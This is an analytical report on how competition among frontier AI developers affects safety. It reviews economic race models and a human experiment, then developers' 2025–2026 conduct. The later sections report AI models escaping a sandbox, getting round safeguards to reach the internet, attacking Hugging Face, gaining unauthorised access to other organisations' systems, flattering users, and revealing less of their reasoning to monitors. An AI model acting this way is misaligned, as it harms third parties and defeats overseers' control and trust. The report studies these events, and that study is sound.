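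Waiting too long here means waiting longer than is best for the firms' combined profits, though other people may benefit from the delay. In the example with 86% accurate tests, suppose consumers gain four times as much from a safe model as the firms do. If a catastrophe would cause losses greater than about 16 times one period's profit, society is better off when both firms wait than when both release. Frontier developers and some of their critics fear much larger losses.

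### What the models leave out

The model by Choi and colleagues has only two firms. A third firm would add a rival that might release first, but would also shrink each firm's market share. The models in the next section vary the number of firms and how quickly followers copy.

In the main version, firms selling side by side do not compete on price. If price competition cut their profit per customer by 10%, the points at which they change their behaviour in the perfect-testing example would rise from 0.67 and 0.84 to about 0.75 and 0.87. Lower prices weaken the race because they make being first less valuable. Choi and colleagues examined a similar squeeze on profits with imperfect tests. It reduced each firm's incentive to rush, but it reduced the firms' joint incentive to release early by more. In some cases, this made firms more likely to rush when they would have earned more by waiting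 together.

Firms can also withdraw an unsafe model after one accident, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. An unsafe open-weight model would therefore do harm in both periods. A publisher that had to pay for all of that harm would not release early in the example at any value of k. If it did not have to pay for the later harm, it would have no such reason to wait, even though rushing would do more damage.

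Finally, the model assumes that each firm's only safety decision is when to release, though Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real firms also decide how much to spend on making their models safe. The model also assumes that nothing can go wrong before release. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from selling it. Postponing a release would not prevent such an accident if the developer kept building more capable models in the meantime.

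## What more rivals and faster copying do to development speed

If the danger lies in building a more capable model, how fast developers build matters more than when they release. A more contestable market adds rivals and shortens leads, because followers copy the leader sooner. In most of the formal models, extra rivals make each developer build faster, while shorter leads make it build more slowly. In those models, the net effect of easier entry on speed depends on which of the two changes more.

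### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if one of them builds it.

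A simple example, not theirs, suggests why. Suppose an industry spends 100 on speed, split equally among its firms, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. With two firms, one that moves 1 from safety to speed raises its chance from 50% to about 50.5%. With ten firms, the same move raises its chance from 10% to about 10.9%, almost twice the gain.

The model also has a critical number of firms, beyond which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 1, and winning is worth 1 if there is no catastrophe. A firm on its own would expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from AGI and would not build it. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, a firm expects −0.6 if it stays out and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins. In the University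 of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The critical number also determines whether limits on resources, such as computing power, make the race safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they put some of the extra into safety. Beyond the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

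Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that other policies, including mergers and binding commitments, could help in some circumstances. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too. A government-backed project that put safety first could also lower the risk, partly by making private firms more cautious. An additional competitor can therefore make the race safer if it is less eager to win than the others.

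### Why two rivals can be worse than five

An earlier paper by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The developer with the loosest limits sets the risk for all, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same limits.

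A lone developer has already won and takes no risk. With two developers, each can gain by slightly loosening its limits. As more arrive, a small loosening does less to help a developer beat all the others, while a catastrophe is just as bad for it. Two is therefore the most dangerous number of developers, provided that none values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

Polborn's numerical example shows how large the effect is. Suppose each developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and limits that are 10% looser than a rival's give it odds of about 1.33 to 1 against that rival. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and just under 5% with five. (There is always a worse equilibrium in which everyone drops all limits, because nobody gains by being the only careful one.)

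Who the third developer is matters much more than how many developers there are. If the third values winning three times as much as the other two do, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 15%, because the most eager developer determines how much risk all of them take. Open entry makes it more likely that such a developer will enter the race.

The risk also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. If a developer with 10% looser limits had about 17-to-1 odds of winning, two developers would run a 42% risk instead of 6.7%. Fast copying should make a small advantage less decisive, so in this model too it makes the race safer.

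The two models differ partly in how a newcomer affects existing developers. In the first model, more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, so each has less. In Polborn's model, each developer's technology is as strong as it would have been with fewer rivals. Chips were scarce in 2026, so a new laboratory would have had to take some from the others, as in the first model. A technology giant that already owns its chips would be closer to a newcomer in Polborn's model.

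### What a month's delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much a month's delay must improve safety before a developer will accept it. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's business. Going more slowly usually lowers the risk, because safety research has more time to accumulate.

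Let N be the number of laboratories and r the monthly rate at which they discount the future. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by roughly 1 + c, where c is the contest sensitivity. The prize for leading the market makes up a share p of everything the laboratories have at stake, and the rest is business that each keeps whether it wins or loses.

If one laboratory arrives a month earlier, it gains r because its profits come sooner. Its chance of winning also rises by c(N − 1)/N² from 1/N. Since it expects to receive 1/N of everything at stake, that rise adds c(N − 1)p/N to the value of its business.

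Against this, the laboratory's faster work adds to the risk. Call V the amount by which a month's delay would reduce the total hazard if every laboratory delayed. One laboratory's work accounts for only an Nth of that, so the month it saves adds V/N. It will slow down only if

V/N ≥ r + c(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that a month's delay has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + c(N − 1)p

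If a rule slowed every laboratory equally, no laboratory's odds of winning would change, and the group would take the whole hazard into account. It would accept a month's delay whenever V was at least r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% and c at about 7.5%. With three laboratories, p is 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. At that hurdle, a month's delay by all three would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A fourth laboratory brings business of its own, so p falls to 0.43, but the hurdle still rises because there is another rival to beat.

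| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories, c halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Making the laboratories do more safety research also makes them race harder, which offsets some of the benefit. If each of the three used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, it would raise the share it uses for capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

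### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three competing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability, then chose the value of c that made them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for being first would have to be if developers were racing, but it can't show that they are.

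A lower estimate of the danger narrows the gap between racing and a common rule. If full-speed development had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the hurdle for three laboratories would be 1.7% a month, and a common rule would cut the risk to about 4%. If that chance were below roughly 12%, no value of c would fit the assumed race, because impatience and each laboratory's disregard for the risk to the others would already push them past the assumed pace.

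The result that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them also depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at any common speed is the same however many laboratories there are. Under that assumption, each extra laboratory shrinks the share of the hazard that the others take into account. If every laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, the hurdle is 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, extra rivals no longer make each laboratory faster. The total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which go up to five laboratories, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

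### When a lead does not last

Faster copying might reduce the risk, and the best sign of this is the table's fourth row. Quick followers and easy switching weaken the first-mover advantage, which in Gan's model means a lower c. Halving c for three laboratories reduces the risk from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one laboratory does.

The hurdle formula also gives the amount of copying that would cancel the effect of another rival. At Gan's value of c, which measures the advantage of being first, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5. When a fourth laboratory joins three, the hurdle stays at 8.3% if copying lowers c by a quarter, so that a year's head start only doubles the odds. When a third joins two, c has to fall by 43% to keep the hurdle unchanged. In this model, easier entry would therefore slow the race if it lowered c by more than these amounts, and speed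 it up if it lowered c by less.

In Gan's most extreme case of copying, every laboratory immediately publishes what it learns about capability, so all of them work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research brings everyone's arrival forward and adds to everyone's risk in the same proportion, so it weighs earlier arrival against risk as a common rule would. The hurdle falls to r, and the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace, with a 69-month period and a 6% risk, regardless of how many laboratories there are.

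Gan points out that, in practice, releases come late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Delaying publication gives a developer a head start for as long as the delay lasts.

The idea also differs from what publishers of open-weight models do now. They publish a finished model but may keep their methods private, and the leading developers publish neither. A follower that publishes its model reduces the leaders' advantage, but the leaders still have private research to protect. Gan's model is also limited to AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It leaves out attackers who use a published model, for whom open release removes an obstacle.

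### Holding back without a regulator

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, can watch each other and change speed, so they may hold back together without a rule. They risk disaster only beyond a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. At full speed, a firm's capability grows by 1 per unit of time, while the threshold rises by g, which is less than 1. Pacing means keeping capability at the threshold, so that it grows at speed g.

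A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. If both race, their profits grow at a − b. If both pace, their profits grow at g(a − b) and they face no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to growth but exposes them to the hazard. Pacing is better for the two of them once the effective hazard, a constant rate that has the same effect on the value of racing as the real, changing danger, exceeds

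(1 − g)(a − b)

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it loses (1 − g)a in growth and its rival's progress hurts it whether it slows or not. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)a.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half. In equilibrium, the firms race if the effective hazard is below 0.5 and pace if it is above 1. In between, either can happen. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm is worth 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race, but if both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone.

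Easier switching between suppliers might raise b, since a better rival would take more customers. If b rises from 1 to 1.5, the upper boundary stays at 1, but the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because racing together now adds less to profits. The firms then have more to gain from holding back together, but they can still get stuck in a race. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, with b at 1, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper boundary from 1 to 0.2.

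Both firms keep pacing in the middle region because each expects the other to race if it stops. Hiding models until release weakens that threat, and how much secrecy the firms can tolerate depends on the danger.

Suppose the hazard is constant once a firm passes the threshold. In the example with b at 1, pacing survives at a hazard of 0.9 if models stay hidden for no more than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. If the hazard is above 1, pacing survives however long models stay hidden.

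Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. If a developer keeps its best model private to prevent copying, rivals have less reason to trust that it is slowing development.

### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more that round, whatever the rival did. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

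The player who had moved furthest won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

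The rules offer one possible explanation. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4. The chance of a setback is only 10% even in the riskiest group, so the expected payoff there is about 99. A single unsafe round raised the expected payoff in every group, so the maximum risk may have mattered less than it seemed to.

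The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round, controlling for the player's own last move and position. Players could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk throughout. Such visibility may let firms reward restraint, but here it also let unsafe play spread.

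The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less secure. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. That result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they describe the results as associations rather than proof of cause.

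The experiment also differs from the models because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in the models would hurt everyone. The experiment always had two players, so it can't show how people respond when a third joins halfway through.

### An entrant that has agreed to nothing

Gan, Polborn, and Fudenberg and Koh all fix the number of competitors before the race begins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask how the risk changes with the size of the market and what a cautious public entrant would do. None of this work shows outsiders entering because existing firms have slowed down, although Baumol's theory suggests they would. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, pacing makes each firm worth 16% more than racing does. If entry were free, that extra value would attract newcomers.

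Gan's figures give a rough idea of the damage one outsider could do. Suppose three laboratories follow the common rule and face a 6% risk. A fourth, just as well equipped, enters and spends half its computing power on capability, as the three did when they were racing. If it adds as much danger as one of them did then, the risk rises to about 41%. That is still well below the 75% the three would face if they raced, but the outsider undoes about half of the reduction in risk that their restraint achieved.

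The outsider may also lead the others to give up. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace alone, the other two cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The others are less likely to slow in response when there are more laboratories. Among N equal laboratories, they match a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each keeps regardless. Any prize is enough with two laboratories, but it must be worth more than 3 times that business with three and more than 8 times with four. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up to take the slower laboratory's place, provided they have computing power left to move.

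More rivals also make trust harder to maintain. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens. When that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. If a developer faces five rivals and thinks each is 95% likely to stop when the others do, it can be only 77% sure that all five will stop, assuming their decisions are independent. It would probably put the chance below 95% for a newcomer without a track record.

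How soon an outsider could do this damage depends on whether it needs the leaders' work. If the leaders went at half speed while the developer of the best open-weight model, about three months behind, kept up the old pace, it would catch up in about six months. But a follower that relies on distilling the leaders' models, or on knowing what has already worked for them, would slow down when they did. Fast copying therefore threatens restraint less than it seems to, because much of the follower's speed comes from the leaders' work. The outsiders most likely to break an arrangement are those with enough chips and researchers to go on alone, and the sunk cost of frontier development keeps them few.

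## What AI developers have done when rivals moved

The clearest case of a newcomer hurrying an established developer came in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, with test scores close to those of OpenAI's best public model. A week later Sam Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It published the agent's system card, a safety report, on 25 February.

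A developer can bring a launch forward without shortening its tests if the model has already passed them. The late system card also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI first offered deep research only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and published the card when it opened the product to cheaper plans.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with the six months testers had for GPT-4. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its safety rules shortly after reports of the shorter reviews.

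OpenAI gave a different reason for faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still examine some models in depth. Automated tests may well check more in a day than people check in a month, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of care. But automated tests check for dangers their designers have thought of, and the late discoveries about GPT-4 suggest that people need time to find some dangers.

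Other developers also released models without an accompanying safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. The next day it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release.

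A late report doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests. Established companies publish late too, including Google, one of the richest in the industry. Developers can also publish on time when they are rushing to catch up with a rival. After Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and put other projects on hold. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and published its system card the same day.

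### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Under rules revised on 15 April 2025, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The revision added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

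Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics Fortune (2025) reported on. Anthropic had already put an exception similar to OpenAI's in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them.

The argument for the exception is strongest when the danger comes from attackers. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop ten attacks a year, but a rival's unguarded model lets eight of them go ahead anyway. Dropping the safeguards would then allow two more attacks a year rather than ten. The argument fails for loss of control, because a rival's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's easier to control. OpenAI's exception doesn't distinguish between the two dangers, although its rules cover AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber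 threats.

The exception also gives open-weight developers some influence over OpenAI's standards. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, and users can remove its safeguards. If OpenAI counted that model as a high-risk system, the case for OpenAI's own safeguards against attackers might be strong for only about three months after each release.

The threat of a careless entrant does not trigger OpenAI's exception, because the rival must have released something. OpenAI does not appear to have announced using it. The company may have meant it mainly as a warning to governments that voluntary safeguards have limits, or as legal cover.

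### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and the protection each required, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put that protection in place in time.

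Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *Time*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." *Time* reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

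Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought blaming competitive pressure was not wrong but left a lot out. He also reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word and that some now put no value on any developer's voluntary commitments.

Reasons other than competition are also plausible. The promise constrained Anthropic little while its models were far from the danger levels, and more as they came closer. Even a company with no rivals would lose revenue by pausing, so it might want to be released from the promise. The old rule also depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold, which is hard to tell. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached its early warning threshold for automated research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section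 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them, which gave METR something to review. The revision therefore let outsiders see more of what Anthropic was doing, even though it weakened one of the company's promises about its future conduct. Anthropic can still rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and its list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

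### Safeguards that rivals copied

OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic published its first. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks.

Amodei attributes the copying to competition for staff. When recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had told them. He has "sometimes" seen similar effects among customers and the media.

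Pressure from researchers could improve safety practices that customers can't see, because researchers can learn what happens inside a company. This pressure depends on rivals, since unhappy researchers need somewhere else to go. OpenAI's turn towards caution in September 2026 followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

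Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that candidates for jobs at Anthropic may praise a practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer, which gives other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also objects that a leader who pulls others towards better practices pulls them towards superintelligence too.

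Government pressure could also explain much of the copying. Britain asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Frameworks are also easy to copy, because a company can publish one without changing how it works.

### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software with it. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Amodei later wrote that the model had shown that frontier AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage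 in finding flaws was less clear.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, which is the best evidence of restraint in a product release. But followers usually take longer than that to catch up, so Anthropic probably lost few customers to them. It also had other reasons to hold back, since a limited release made the model harder to distil and needed fewer scarce chips, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its abilities. The weaker-model safeguard is harder to explain by self-interest, since it made the product worse for some honest customers. By September, Anthropic was advertising fewer interruptions.

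### Two delays in training

The training delays of 2026 set back developers' progress as well as their sales. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) dates the delay to September and attributes it to a model that got round security safeguards to reach the internet. The two reports may describe the same pause or different ones.

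*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Altman accepted that the shift to safety would have a cost. He also said in a post covered in Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's rivals had not slowed down at that point.

A shortage of chips may have made the pause cheaper. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A developer in that position can use the chips it takes off training to serve customers, though Siddiqui does not report that OpenAI did this.

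In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei could therefore have written the essay out of sincere fear of the technology, an interest in preserving the status quo, or both.

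On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. By his estimate, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over China, or almost half by Raschka's estimate of 93 days for open-weight models.

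Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, its researchers would do without the newest one for 56 days, or about 15% of the year. They could keep using the previous model, so progress would slow by less than 15%.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the delay. One, replying to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder for Chinese companies, causing them to fall behind. If so, Anthropic could slow down because the threat from followers had weakened. Anthropic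 may also have delayed training because it had less need to impress investors with a new model than it did a month earlier. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The delay also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic had just set a new record on Epoch AI's index, and under the narrower promise it kept in February, it would delay only when it was in the lead.

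OpenAI answered later the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass the check. It also argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

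A company gives up nothing by agreeing to principles without a threshold, so OpenAI's earlier pause is much better evidence of restraint. Monitoring was also getting harder that autumn. Mills had reported in September that the newest models revealed less about how they reached their answers.

### What incidents have cost

If customers punished dangerous behaviour, OpenAI's sales should have suffered after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its non-profit mission, says the agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. It also criticises OpenAI for quickly resuming training and testing of the same models after only a partial fix.

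OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, which included the August pause, was almost three times as high as a year earlier. In September the company had more customers for its most expensive plan than it could serve. Revenue growth then reportedly stalled in October and November. But OpenAI had cut the price of one model by 80%, so customers must buy five times as many tokens of it to keep its revenue level. The sign-up freeze and competition from Anthropic may also have contributed. The published figures are not enough to determine how much, if anything, the incident cost.

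On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer systems. Ten weeks later it completed its record share sale. Investors may have demanded a lower price because of the incidents, but nobody can know what they would have paid otherwise.

Customers had little reason to leave in either case, because the incidents happened in tests and the victims were other organisations. But OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o affected its own users, and the company soon withdrew it. The agents' behaviour hurt OpenAI more through public scrutiny than through lost customers. On 30 September, for example, METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI (Painter, 2026).

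### What outside reviewers and staff think

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

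Competition among developers to make models more capable is worrying because each new generation weakens the main reason METR found for thinking the previous one safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. For the November review, METR saw much more of the company's data. Five days after METR published that review, Anthropic told investors that it now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The training delay became public three weeks later. METR's findings may have influenced both decisions, or Anthropic may have been moving that way already.

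Employees were less reassured than METR. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

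Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse but would not end the race, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its 14-day wait is the only measure described here that restricts the use of a finished model inside the company.

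### Why these cases cannot settle the cause

Goolsbee and Syverson could compare routes that Southwest threatened with routes that it did not. Nobody can do the same for frontier AI, because every leading developer faced the same rivals over the same months. Between early 2025 and late 2026, trailing developers caught up faster, models became more dangerous, and governments took more interest in them. Any of these changes could have altered what the companies did. Anthropic faced strong rivals both in February, when it dropped its promise to pause, and in November, when it delayed training.

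The companies also have reasons to slant their accounts. A developer that wants to save money on testing would rather blame its rivals than admit that motive, while one that is about to sell shares or faces new laws gains from seeming careful. Because the bias runs in both directions, the number of reported cases on each side is weak evidence of how often developers loosen or tighten their safeguards.

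Even an honest company may not know about all of its models' incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three. The company discovered a fourth, from January, only while gathering files to share with METR, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Competitors may report fewer incidents because they have searched less.

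Better data would include the dates when developers began testing each model, when they planned to release it and when they did. Researchers could then check whether tests became shorter after a rival's surprise launch, such as DeepSeek's in January 2025. Records of the staff and computing power used for each test would show whether shorter tests were also smaller. Comparing weekly cancellations before and after an incident would show whether customers cared about it.

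With release dates alone, researchers would need years to tell whether a rival's launch shortens testing. Suppose testing times vary by about ten days from model to model, and a rival's launch shortens them by five. Researchers would need about 63 releases that followed a rival's launch and 63 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the leading developers together release 30 models a year, collecting that many would take about four years. Planned dates would shorten the wait, because researchers could compare each model's testing with the developer's earlier plan. If plans usually slip by only about four days, a dozen releases of each kind would be enough.

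## Safety rules, agreements to slow down, and open entry

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no such promise. A law that binds every developer would address that problem, and an agreement among the developers might too. Either could also make it harder for new companies to enter the market, which would benefit the established developers whatever their motives.

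### What a safety rule costs a newcomer

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 billion (about OpenAI's level in late 2026) | 0.02% |

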